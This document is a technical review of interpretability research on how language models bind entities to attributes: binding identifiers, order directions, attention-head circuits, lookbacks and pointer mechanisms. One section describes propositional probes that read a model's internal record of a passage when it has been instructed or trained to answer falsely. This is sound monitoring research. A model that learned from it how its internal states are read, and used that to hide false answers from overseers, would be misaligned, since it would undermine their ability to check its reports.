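Feng and Steinhardt expected the poor result for biographies. A biography is about a sentence long, so no single token holds the attribute, and they doubted that they could alter its identifier at one token.

The "respectively" format is the most informative because it puts the names closer together. The second name comes two tokens after the first in "Alice and Bob live in...", compared with nine in the capitals task. If the difference vector encoded distance in tokens, vectors from one format should work badly in the other, but they worked almost as well as the task's own vectors. Feng and Steinhardt suggested that models might reserve a subspace (a limited set of directions) for binding in any task. Perhaps the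 tasks share these vectors because every list has a first, second and third item.

### A direction along which order increases

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for order directly in model activations. Each prompt lists seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and ends with a question such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the activation at the box's letter in the question ("Z" here) from 1,000 prompts and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, without using any information about order.

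In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one of these directions sorted the boxes by their position in the list. Boxes in the same position clustered together regardless of their letters, and the clusters were arranged in list order. Dai and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

They then moved the activation of the first box along this direction and let the model answer:

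$$x^* = x + \alpha B^\top (Bx + \beta v)$$

Here $B$ reads off the activation's coordinates in the subspace, $B^\top$ converts coordinates back into a full activation, $v$ is the size of one step, $\beta$ is the number of steps, and $\alpha$ scales the whole change. Each step should move the answer one place down the list. One of their examples went like this:

| Steps added for Box Z | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
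|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object that many places after the coffee | stone | map | coat | string | watch | meat |
| Model's answer | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The answer after three steps is wrong. Dai and colleagues explain that each place covers a range along the direction, so a fixed-size step can stay within one range or skip over another. In the three examples they print in full, 15 of 18 answers are the expected object. Over whole datasets, each object's score peaked at roughly the number of steps that should select it.

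This result is evidence about the pointer, which the earlier mean interventions did not change because they altered only the list. Changing the order information in the question changed the answer, as expected if the model retrieves the attribute by matching identifiers. Dai and colleagues did not study how the list's tokens come to hold the order information or how the model uses it to find the answer.

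The order direction also leaves much of the model's behavior unexplained. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe these results on seven pairs as having low faithfulness, and contrast them with the strong results on two or three pairs. The most common answer can shift steadily even when many individual prompts don't follow the prediction.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the lists so that they mentioned each object and box in the same order but no longer put one inside the other, as in "the coffee and Box Z are scattered around". The coordinates of objects and boxes along the direction were still strongly correlated, though slightly less than before. So the direction mainly encodes order of mention, whether or not anything is bound. The model apparently uses this order information for binding, but the information does not itself represent the coffee as being in Box Z.

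### Token position and group index

Feng and Steinhardt found that binding is independent of position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call retrieval by order the "positional mechanism", but they use "position" in a different sense, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

Feng and Steinhardt moved activations to new token positions, which left any record of order inside them intact, and the answers hardly changed. Dai and colleagues changed the record of order but left token positions alone, and the answers did change. Together, the two experiments suggest that the model retrieves by recorded order rather than by where the tokens are in the text. The positional mechanism uses the group index rather than the token position. For example, the question about Ann leads the model to the second group, and it returns the food from that group.

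Dai and colleagues also checked this by putting filler such as "I will find out that" before the list, which shifts every token position but keeps the boxes in the same order. The coordinate along the order direction correlated strongly with order and almost not at all with the length of the filler.

Filler at the start moves all the boxes equally, so on its own it can't rule out a record of each box's distance from the start of the list. For that, they used a repeated clause:

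- "The PC is in Box A, the PC is in Box A, the bell is in Box F"
- "The PC is in Box A, the bell is in Box F, the map is in Box H"

Box F in the upper list and Box H in the lower list have the same token position, and both are in the third clause, but F is the second distinct box in its list and H is the third. The activations still lined up by this order, so the model seems to track the order of distinct entities rather than of clauses. In a list without repeats, this order is the same as the group index. The evidence is a visual comparison of plots, with no measure of how well they agree.

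### Reading bindings from activations

Feng and colleagues wanted to use identifiers to monitor a model. If the activations show which attribute belongs to whom, an observer could learn how the model has understood a passage even when it answers falsely. To do this, the observer needs to know which part of an activation is the identifier and how the identifier for a name corresponds to the one for that person's country, as well as how identifiers differ from each other.

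They assumed that some matrix $H$ measures this correspondence, so that $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(j)$ is large when $k = j$ and small otherwise. To find it in Tulu-2-13b, they took lists such as "John lives in Spain. Mary lives in Singapore" and moved the two identifiers to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess. They then considered adding a vector $x$ to the first name and subtracting it from the second, and doing the same to the countries with a vector $y$. Let $F(x, y)$ be the average probability of the correct country over both questions. Changing only the names does not help, because the countries still have nothing to match them with, so near the midpoint we would expect

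$$F(x,y) \approx 0.5 + x^\top H y, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad H \approx \nabla_x \nabla_y F$$

The matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) shows which pairs of directions restore binding when both change together. Feng and colleagues kept the 50 strongest of the 5,120 directions. They found these directions using lists of two people, and the same directions also worked for swaps in lists of three.

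The monitoring tool, which they call propositional probes, has two stages.

1. Small linear classifiers look at each token's activation and report whether it represents one of 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods or 14 occupations, or none of these.
2. For each country, food or occupation found, the tool selects the name whose activation is most similar to it within the binding subspace, and outputs the pair, for example LivesIn(Carol, Italy).

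The second stage lets the method use 131 word directions and one measure of similarity instead of a separate detector for each of the 60 × 71 = 4,260 possible facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the main contribution of binding as letting researchers detect concepts first and then combine them into propositions.

Feng and colleagues trained the classifiers on template sentences giving six facts about two people. They tested the classifiers on similar sentences, on stories that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote from the same facts, and on Spanish translations of those stories. For comparison, they asked the model about each fact directly. In the table, overlap is the number of facts in both the output and the correct set, divided by the number in at least one of them.

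| Passages | All six facts correct: probes | All six facts correct: asking | Overlap: probes | Overlap: asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Template sentences after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer Spanish questions wrongly | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

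When nothing interferes with the model, asking it about the passage works at least as well as using the probes. The probes are more useful when an instruction or extra training makes the model answer falsely, because its internal record of the passage stays mostly accurate.

Many of the probes' errors on stories have little to do with binding. The classifiers found all the right names in 99% of the stories, foods in 85%, countries in 92% and occupations in 88%. If errors in these four categories were independent, the probes would get all six facts right in only 68% of the stories even with perfect binding. They actually did so in 55%. For the Spanish stories, the same calculation gives 35%, and the actual figure is 26%.

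The choice of subspace mattered much more. Feng and colleagues also tried distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a subspace where swaps change the answer as intended. With a 50-dimensional DAS subspace, the probes never got all six facts right in a template passage, and the overlap was 0.35. A tool that found every word but gave all the attributes to one person would score 0.33, because it would get three facts right and three wrong.

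This subspace seems to record more than order, though order does matter somewhat. Adding up to a full clause of description between a name and its country did not reduce the probes' accuracy, so token distance doesn't seem to matter. Some passages introduced Alice and Bob together, then placed "the latter" in Germany and "the former" in France, so the countries appeared in the reverse order of the people. The probes got both countries right in 44% of these passages. Matching by order alone would score 0%, and assigning each country at random would score 25%. In most of the failures, the probes assigned both countries to one person, and requiring a different person for each country raised the score to 76%.

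A plausible reading is that a person's identifier comes from the order in which people are introduced, and a country then takes on the identifier of the person it belongs to. In Feng and colleagues' plots, "the latter" had the same identifier as the name it referred to. On this account, Germany should get Bob's identifier even though it is the first country mentioned, but its position in the text interferes.

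### A second index for the relation

A single index per person is not enough when a passage gives several facts of the same type about each person. Suppose Sean was born in Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. Both Austin and Berlin are associated with Jose, so his index alone cannot determine which city he lives in.

In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found that the activation at "Berlin" encodes two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. They used partial least squares, a regression method for finding directions that predict given labels. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, two to five directions were enough to predict both numbers almost perfectly. When they plotted the activations along the two main directions, the attributes formed a rough grid, with people along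 one axis and relations along the other.

They asked questions by analogy, such as "Sean is to Perm as Jose is to what?", so that the model could not just match the wording of the passage. When they moved the activation at "Berlin" across the grid, the model's score for "Berlin" was highest in its original cell and fell smoothly outside it. Shifting the relation index at "Perm" in the question raised the score of the answer with the new index. Moving activations in random directions had little or no effect. These experiments go beyond Feng and Steinhardt's experiments with triples, where one of the three terms was always constant.

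However, the relation index depends partly on the meaning of the words. When two relations had similar meanings, such as hating one job and disliking another, their attributes had similar coordinates. At least this second coordinate therefore doesn't fit the binding identifier hypothesis, which describes an abstract mark that is independent of meaning.

The coordinates also depended on the subject matter. Directions fitted to one domain predicted the indices in another with mixed success. Predictions improved after Dai and colleagues added a vector to correct for the difference between domains. But their formula uses a separate average for each cell, so the vector would move each cell's average to the right place even if the two domains arranged their cells quite differently. An improvement from a single correction for all the cells would be more convincing evidence of a shared grid. Feng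 and Steinhardt's vectors needed no such correction, possibly because they were differences between activations, which cancel any constant offset between domains.

### Can a direction work without the model using it?

Most of these experiments alter only part of an activation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a change can produce the predicted answer even if the model does not normally store the information in that part.

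To swap one direction $v$ of unit length, an experimenter replaces the original activation $h_o$ with

$$h' = h_o + (v\cdot h_c - v\cdot h_o)\,v$$

where $h_c$ is the activation from the counterfactual run. Makelov and colleagues considered a tiny network that copies its input $x$. Its three hidden units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$. The input reaches the output only through the third unit. The first varies but has no effect, and the second could have an effect but is always zero.

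Suppose the original input is 1, the counterfactual input is 5, and we swap the component along the direction halfway between the first and second units, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This direction appears to be where the network stores its input, although the swap did not change the third unit. The swap produced this output because the difference between the two inputs in the unused first unit activated the dormant second unit.

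Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence that mentions Mary and John at a store and ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model should answer "Mary", and it partly relies on which of the two names came first. They used DAS to find a direction for this order inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The MLP's 3,072 hidden values feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on the rest of the model.

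Swapping the direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the correct name, even though swapping the entire set of hidden values did not reduce it at all. Without the part of the direction that the model ignores, the effect dropped to 13.5%. Swapping a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, so on average the model came to prefer the other name. Without the ignored part, this swap still removed 127.5%.

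In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion". They applied the same check to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Part of that unit's direction also consists of changes that the output ignores, such as raising $h_3$ by 2 while lowering $h_2$ by 1. Without this part, the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would wrongly reject the third unit too. They also noted that the MLP swap changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several such components together could change the answer.

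Wu and colleagues seem right that the check alone can't settle the matter. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of the three units depend on the choice of axes, and that rotating the axes would make the misleading direction the faithful one. In a real transformer, however, such a rotation would have to mix values from different components, so the concern remains. Researchers disagree less about what to do in practice. Wu and colleagues want experimenters to learn directions from many examples and test them on new ones, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) cites Makelov and colleagues' advice to intervene on the residual stream.

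The mean interventions on identifiers provide fairly strong evidence because they act on the residual stream and use vectors that Feng and Steinhardt computed from averages, without training them to change any answers. The experimenter adds the same vector regardless of how the activation varies, so variation along a direction the model ignores can't activate a dormant one. The geometry test is weaker evidence about normal behavior, since it shows that the model can use identifiers it doesn't normally produce. Large steps along the order direction are also weaker evidence, since they may push activations outside their usual range.

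The Hessian method searches beyond the directions that vary in ordinary prompts, so it could pick up dormant ones. It should not pick up ignored directions, because moving along them leaves $F$ unchanged and the derivative is zero. Misleading swaps need both kinds. DAS is the most exposed to them, and its failure in the binding experiments shows that testing on new words may not be enough. Feng and colleagues trained and tested DAS on different names and countries, and its subspace still let them swap the first two people. It failed only when they tried to swap the second and third.

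A more general objection is that experimenters may have too much freedom in matching activations to an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under mild assumptions, a sufficiently complex matching function can map any network to any algorithm. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the Mary and John task even with randomly initialized models, which can't do the task. The binding experiments avoid this extreme because they either use only linear directions or swap whole activations, which requires no fitted function. But using only linear directions assumes that bindings are stored linearly. If a model stored part of a binding in a nonlinear form, linear methods could miss it, and a more flexible method that found it would be less convincing.

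## How attention heads fetch the bound attribute

Changing an identifier can redirect an answer, but the model must still match the identifiers and bring the attribute to the last token. Only attention heads move information between tokens, so some of them must do this. LLaMA-7B has 1,024 heads, and most probably matter little for any one question. To find the heads that matter, researchers replace the outputs of individual heads and see how the answer changes.

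### Specifying what a swap should do

Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, looked for the parts of LLaMA-13B that fetch the value of a variable in short arithmetic problems. Suppose the original prompt sets x to 20 and y to 11 and asks for x + y. They hypothesized that some components copy the 20 to the last token, where later layers add the 11. Copying the outputs of those components from a counterfactual run should then have these effects:

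| Counterfactual prompt | Answer after the swap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x = 50, y = 11, asks for x + y | 61 | The components now deliver 50 |
| x = 20, y = 11, asks for x − y | 31, as before | They deliver 20 whatever the operation |

Davies and colleagues call each requirement a desideratum. Both are needed to rule out a component that holds the finished sum, which would also turn the answer into 61 in the top row but would turn 31 into 9 in the bottom row.

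LLaMA-13B has 1,600 heads and 40 MLPs, far too many to try every combination. Desiderata-based masking instead gives each component a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and sets its output to

$$w\,v + (1-w)\,v_c$$

where $v$ is what the component computes in the original run, given any swaps in earlier layers, and $v_c$ is its output in the counterfactual run. A weight of 1 leaves the component alone and a weight of 0 swaps it completely. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together to satisfy the desiderata, with a penalty for swapping many components, and the weights are rounded to 0 or 1 at the end. Because the weights change together, the search can find components that affect the answer only in combination.

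The search selected nine heads, all in layers 11 to 19, and one MLP. On new problems, swapping these ten components gave the counterfactual's answer 84% of the time when x changed, and preserved the original answer 82% of the time when the operation changed. On multiplication problems, which the search had not used, the figures were 84% and 91%. Davies and colleagues checked only the first digit of each answer. Without the requirement about operations, the search picked ten MLPs in later layers. Swapping these gave the counterfactual's answer 93% of the time when x changed, but preserved the original answer only 11% of the time when the operation changed, presumably because these MLPs carried the result of the calculation.

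This is good evidence that the ten components deliver the value of x. It doesn't show how they select that value over the value of y, because components that copied both numbers to the last token would pass the same tests.

### Tracing the effect of one head on another

To learn how heads select a value, researchers need to know what each head receives from earlier ones. Path patching isolates the direct effect of a sending head on a receiving head. Swapping a head's output doesn't isolate this effect, because the change can reach the answer by many routes. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to study how GPT-2 Small chooses between two names.

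1. Run the model on the original and counterfactual prompts and save the output of every head.
2. Run the original again with the sender's output from the counterfactual, holding all the other heads at their original outputs. Record what the receiver would have computed.
3. Run the original once more, replace only the receiver's output with the recorded one, and look at the answer.

The second run blocks any route through a third head but lets the MLPs respond, so an effect that passes through them still counts as direct. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, distinguishes path patching from other kinds of patching by its ability to study how components affect one another.

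### Four groups of heads in the box task

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, used path patching to trace the whole route in LLaMA-7B. Their prompts describe seven boxes, with text like "The apple is in Box F, the coin is in Box Q, ...", and end with "Box F contains the". Each object comes before its box in the list but after it in the final sentence, so the model can't answer by finding the same run of words and copying what came next.

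They worked backward from the answer. The counterfactual prompts had random objects, labels and questions, and the score for each path was the relative change in the probability of the correct object, $(p_{\text{swap}} - p)/p$. If a swap lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.6, for example, the score is −0.25. They began with the heads that had the most negative direct effect on the output, then found the heads with the strongest effect on those, and so on. This gave four groups, listed here in the order in which information flows:

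| Heads | Token where they act | Where they mainly attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 structure readers | "F" in the list | Their own clause | Unknown |
| 20 position detectors | "F" in the question | "F" in the list | The place of the apple |
| 7 position transmitters | The last token, "the" | "F" in the question | The place of the apple |
| 40 value fetchers | The last token, "the" | "apple" | The word "apple" |

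The position transmitters affect the value fetchers' queries, which influences where the value fetchers attend. In the earlier steps, a head instead copies information that a previous group of heads wrote at another token.

The word order requires an indirect route like this one. "Apple" comes before "Box F", so the activation at "apple" contains nothing about F, and a head that queries for F would find no match there. The model can instead find F's earlier occurrence, get that clause's place, and then find the object in the same place.

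The chain is a simplification. Eight of the 20 position detectors are in layer 8 or earlier, and no structure reader comes before layer 8, so those eight can't use the structure readers' output. The groups also overlap because the same head can act at several tokens, and head 23 in layer 11 belongs to three of the four groups.

Path patching shows that these heads affect one another, but it doesn't show what information they pass. To find that out, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based masking with three kinds of counterfactual. Suppose the original list has a key in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a map in Box Z, and the question is about Box X. The counterfactual list has a book in Box A, a cup in Box B and a coin in Box C.

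| Counterfactual question | Answer after the swap | What the heads would carry |
|---|---|---|
| Box B | cup | The object itself |
| Box Y, which is not in the counterfactual list | pot | The label of the box |
| Box C | map | The place of the object in the list |

The search selected all 40 value fetchers as carriers of the object. It selected five of the seven position transmitters and 14 of the 20 position detectors as carriers of the object's position. Swapping the selected heads on new prompts confirmed these roles. The structure readers did not respond clearly to any of the three tests.

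Prakash and colleagues then varied the counterfactual lists to find out what kind of position the transmitters carry. The figures below show how often swapping these heads produced the object in the corresponding place. Guessing among seven objects would produce it 14% of the time.

| Change to the counterfactual list | Predicted object |
|---|---|
| Extra words between an object and its box | 38% |
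| Filler text at the start | 35% |
| An extra clause at the start | 25% |
| Three extra boxes named before the relevant clause | 20% |
| The relevant clause puts the object outside its box ("is not in") | 18% |
| The relevant clause names the box before the object | 16% |

Filler mattered less than extra clauses or boxes, which suggests that the model counts items rather than tokens. Dai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the order direction. Changes to the relevant clause also mattered, so Prakash and colleagues speculated that the model also tracks the relation between object and box.

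Even the best of these figures leaves most answers unexplained. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore count this study, like Dai and colleagues' work on seven boxes, as showing a positional mechanism with low faithfulness. The figures may somewhat understate the mechanism's role, because the experimenters swapped only the selected transmitters and other heads could still have supplied the original position.

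In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same general circuit, with the four groups, in another model, CodeLlama-13B, while studying how models add and remove objects.

### How much of the model's ability the circuit explains

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Prakash and colleagues started with 90 heads and removed those that added less than 1% to performance, which left a circuit of 72. To test it, they replaced the output of every other head with its average over many prompts and left all the MLPs in place. They define the circuit's faithfulness as its accuracy divided by the whole model's accuracy.

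In LLaMA-7B, the circuit and the whole model both scored 0.66, while random circuits of the same size scored 0. So these heads are enough to reach the model's usual accuracy, provided the MLPs are also available.

This kind of faithfulness compares only accuracies, so it doesn't check whether the circuit and the model give the same answer to the same prompt. It can also exceed 1. A larger circuit that Prakash and colleagues found in a fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.77 when they tried it in LLaMA-7B, 1.17 times the full model's accuracy. They speculated that some of the heads left out of the circuit work against the correct answer.

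They also removed each group of heads, both from the whole model and from the circuit. If the circuit contained everything relevant, accuracy would be the same in both cases.

| Heads removed | Whole model | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|
| Value fetchers | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Position transmitters | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Position detectors | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Structure readers | 0.58 | 0.46 |

When either the value fetchers or the position transmitters were removed, the whole model did better than the circuit, so other heads can partly replace them. Some of these may be backup heads, which contribute only when the usual ones are missing. The position detectors seem much harder to replace.

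Prakash and colleagues mainly wanted to see what fine-tuning does to such a circuit. Training LLaMA-7B on arithmetic made it better at the box task, even though the training involved no boxes. They took the 72 heads from the original model and tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions.

| Model | Further training | Whole model | Circuit alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
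| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added weights | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, with all weights | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

The original circuit accounts for most of the new accuracy. A search run directly on Goat-7B found a circuit of 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72. In the tests, its groups of heads appeared to have the same functions as before.

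To find where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues copied head outputs from the fine-tuned models into LLaMA-7B running on the same prompt. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also helped considerably. They concluded that fine-tuning had strengthened the existing mechanism without replacing it.

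I would read the value fetchers' result cautiously.

Their outputs already contain the object, so they would also reflect an improvement at any earlier step. The position transmitters' result is more informative, because it suggests that fine-tuning improved the search as well as the final copying. Comparing lists of heads could also miss changes in how the heads connect. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematical tasks changed a circuit's connections two to three times as much as its components.

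### Pointers, addresses and payloads

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) described this kind of retrieval more generally. They gave the model stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked it what a character believes a container holds. They told the model to answer "unknown" if the character had neither filled the container nor seen it filled.

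Their account starts with ordering identifiers, which mark each character, container and drink as the first or second of its type. In these stories, the identifiers of everything in a sentence match its group index. The model uses them in an operation called a lookback, which has three parts:

- The address is a copy of an identifier at an earlier token.
- The payload is other information at that same token.
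- The pointer is a copy of the same identifier at a later token.

An attention head turns the pointer at the later token into a query and the address at the earlier token into a matching key. The head then attends to the earlier token and copies its payload. The pointer and address need not be identical vectors, as long as the head can match them. The same is true of the binding identifiers of an entity and its attribute.

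In one example story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers, is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. On the proposed account, it answers as follows.

1. It marks Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first of their types, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second. The identifiers are present at the characters and containers in layers 20 to 34.
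2. It copies the identifiers of each character and container to their drink. By layers 33 to 38, "beer" has the address (character 1, container 1) and the payload "drink 1", while "coffee" has the address (character 2, container 2) and the payload "drink 2".
3. When the question names Carla and the cup, it copies their identifiers to the last token by layer 34. They form the pointer (character 2, container 2).
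4. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", and a head brings back "drink 2". This is the binding lookback.
5. "Drink 2" now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56 it matches the identifier at "coffee", and a head brings back the word. This is the answer lookback.

If the question were about Bob and the cup, the pointer would be (character 1, container 2), which matches neither drink. The right answer would then be "unknown", but Prakash, Shapira and colleagues' pseudocode for the algorithm covers only the two matches and doesn't show how the model produces that word.

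For questions like these, tracking a belief means checking whether a character and a container occur in the same group. This is harder than finding one name because the model must match both the character and the container.

### Swapping each part of the lookback

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues tested the steps with interchange interventions on 80 pairs of stories at a time, using only stories that the model answered correctly. The original answer for the story above is "coffee". In one counterfactual story, Carla first fills the cup with tea, and then Bob fills the bottle with another new drink. The question is the same, so the answer is now "tea".

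| Activations swapped | Counterfactual | Answer the account predicts | Layers where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Reverse order, new drinks | beer | 34 to 52 |
| Last token | Reverse order, new drinks | tea | After 56 |
| Both drinks | Same sentences in reverse order | beer | 33 to 38 |
| Characters and containers, with the drinks frozen | Reverse order, new drinks | beer | 20 to 34 |

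We would expect the change from "beer" to "tea" at the last token if the model first held a pointer and then replaced it with the answer. Carla's drink comes first in the counterfactual, so a pointer to it would select the first drink in the original, beer, which is the right answer to neither prompt. After layer 56, the swap gave the counterfactual's answer in all 80 cases. The results were similar when the experimenters swapped only a subspace they had found with desiderata-based masking.

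A vision-language model shows the same separation. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B for the letter inside a given shape in a row of panels. They found that swapping the last token's activation in layers 23 to 29 transferred a pointer indicating a panel, while swapping it from layer 30 onward transferred the letter itself.

The swap at the drinks gives particularly good evidence that the activations there encode order. In both versions of the story, Bob puts beer in the bottle and Carla puts coffee in the cup, and only the order of the sentences differs. The experimenters copied the activations at "beer" in one version over those at "beer" in the other, and did the same for "coffee". If each drink's activations held the names of the matching character and container, the model's answer would not have changed. But it answered "beer"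 when asked about Carla and the cup.

The last row of the table covers a case that Feng and Steinhardt didn't test, since their experiments always froze the rest of the list. With the drinks frozen, giving Carla and the cup the identifier 1 changes the pointer but not the addresses, so the model retrieves beer. When Prakash, Shapira and colleagues let the model recompute the drinks' activations, the pointer and the addresses changed together and the answer mostly stayed the same. This supports the claim that both are copied from a common source.

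The evidence for two separate lookbacks is less direct. In the last-token swaps, the correct character, container and drink always have the same number, so a last token holding (character 1, container 1) would select beer just as well as one holding "drink 1". The swaps alone therefore can't show that the model fetches the drink's identifier before it fetches the drink.

### When one character can see another

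Some stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he should know that the cup contains coffee even though he didn't fill it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues propose a third lookback for this, in which the sentence about visibility gets its own identifier and later tokens use a copy of that identifier to fetch information about the observed character.

The researchers swapped activations between stories in which Bob could and could not see Carla. Swapping them at the visibility sentence changed the model's answer in layers 10 to 23, while swapping them at the question and answer tokens changed it only after layer 31. Between those layers, only swapping both sets of tokens together changed the answer. They interpret this gap as the layers where the address is at one set of tokens and the pointer is at the other, so changing only one produces a mismatch.

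This interpretation is reasonable, but a gap could also appear if many heads moved the information gradually over those layers, because each swap would then change only part of it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues also describe as speculation their view that the payload is the observed character's ordering identifier.

### How far the lookback evidence reaches

The main experiments used two groups. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues repeated them, except for the subspace swaps, in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with similar results. They also tested Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks, and found the same mechanism when no character could see another. None of the three models reliably answered the three-character questions about visibility, so the researchers did not test the third lookback on those stories.

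They found preliminary signs of the same steps in BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories about beliefs. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the last token held a pointer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer after layer 59, close to the layers for the simpler stories. But the subspaces that held the pointer differed considerably between the two sets, so a subspace fitted to one kind of story may not be useful for reading others. By contrast, Feng and Steinhardt found that identifier vectors from one task often work in another.

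Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out another restriction, which is that the questions are always about the last item in a group. The drink comes after both the character and the container, so its activation can store an address made from both. If the question were who filled the cup, the answer would be a name, and the name's activation couldn't contain the cup's identifier because the name comes before the cup. The questions in the box task are about an earlier item, but the evidence for retrieval by position is weaker there. With longer lists and questions about any item, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models also use non-positional pointers.

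### Where a head attends and what it does

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) tested whether the heads that attend to an attribute are the ones that fetch it, using three open models with about a billion active parameters each. The prompts said where two people live and then asked about one of them. In each model, Xu selected the five heads that attended most strongly from the last token to the correct city, relative to the rest of the prompt, and replaced their outputs with averages. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

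| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 49.0% | 79.0% | 91.0% |
| Five that attend to the correct city | +37.4 | −26.6 | −9.2 |
| Those that attend to the previous token | −5.8 | −32.0 | −37.6 |
| Five random heads in the same layers | −7.6 | +6.0 | About −6 |

In Pythia, removing the heads that seemed to fetch the answer made the model much better at the task. In the other two models, heads that attend to the preceding token mattered more.

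Xu attributes the Pythia result to attention sinks, which are heads that direct most of their attention to the first token of a prompt regardless of content. Four of the five selected heads were attention sinks, and Xu suggests that their output interfered with retrieval. When Xu excluded sinks and selected another five heads, removing those five lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. But the explanation is incomplete, because the fifth head in the first selection was not a sink and removing it alone also improved accuracy. Excluding sinks also failed in OLMo, where they included heads that the model needed. Removing the five heads selected after this exclusion changed accuracy by only 0.8 points.

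The selected heads in Pythia attended to the wrong city nearly as much as to the right one, so a stricter selection criterion might have worked better. Pythia is also poor at this task, and Xu tested only one trained copy of each model. Still, Gandikota and colleagues found a smaller difference in the same direction in their vision-language model. Swapping the queries of 32 heads they chose by causal effect redirected the answer in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for 100 heads that an earlier study chose by where the heads attended.

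In the box circuit, this concern applies mainly to the structure readers. Path patching showed that these heads affect the answer, but none of the swaps revealed what they pass on, so Prakash and colleagues named them for where they attend. Swaps that changed the answer as predicted support the roles assigned to the other three groups.

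## Three ways to point to the answer: by position, by name and by direct reference

The lookback experiments found a pointer at the last token that selects an item by its place in the list, but their design made other kinds of pointer hard to detect. In the conference slides *How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger reduce that design to lists of two pairs. The original list pairs Ann with ale and Joe with jam, and the counterfactual list pairs Joe with tea and Ann with pie. Both questions ask what Ann loves. After the swap at the last token, the model answers "jam", the second item in the original list.

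If the swapped activation had held the name "Ann", the answer would have stayed "ale". If it had held a direct reference to "pie", the reference would have matched nothing, because nobody in the original list loves pie. So the answer "jam" shows that position takes precedence in a list of two, but the last token could still hold a name or a reference to the answer as well. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh et al., ICLR 2026) uses prompts designed so that each kind of pointer would produce a different word.

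### One variable for each mechanism

They describe each mechanism as a small causal model with a single intermediate variable. Suppose the question names entity $e_g$ in group $g$ and the answer is $a_g$.

- The positional mechanism stores the group index, $P = g$, and returns $a_P$.
- The lexical mechanism stores the entity in the question, $L = e_g$, and returns the answer from whichever group contains $L$.
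- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer's own token, $R = a_g$, and returns that word if it occurs in the list. If the word does not occur there, the mechanism returns nothing.

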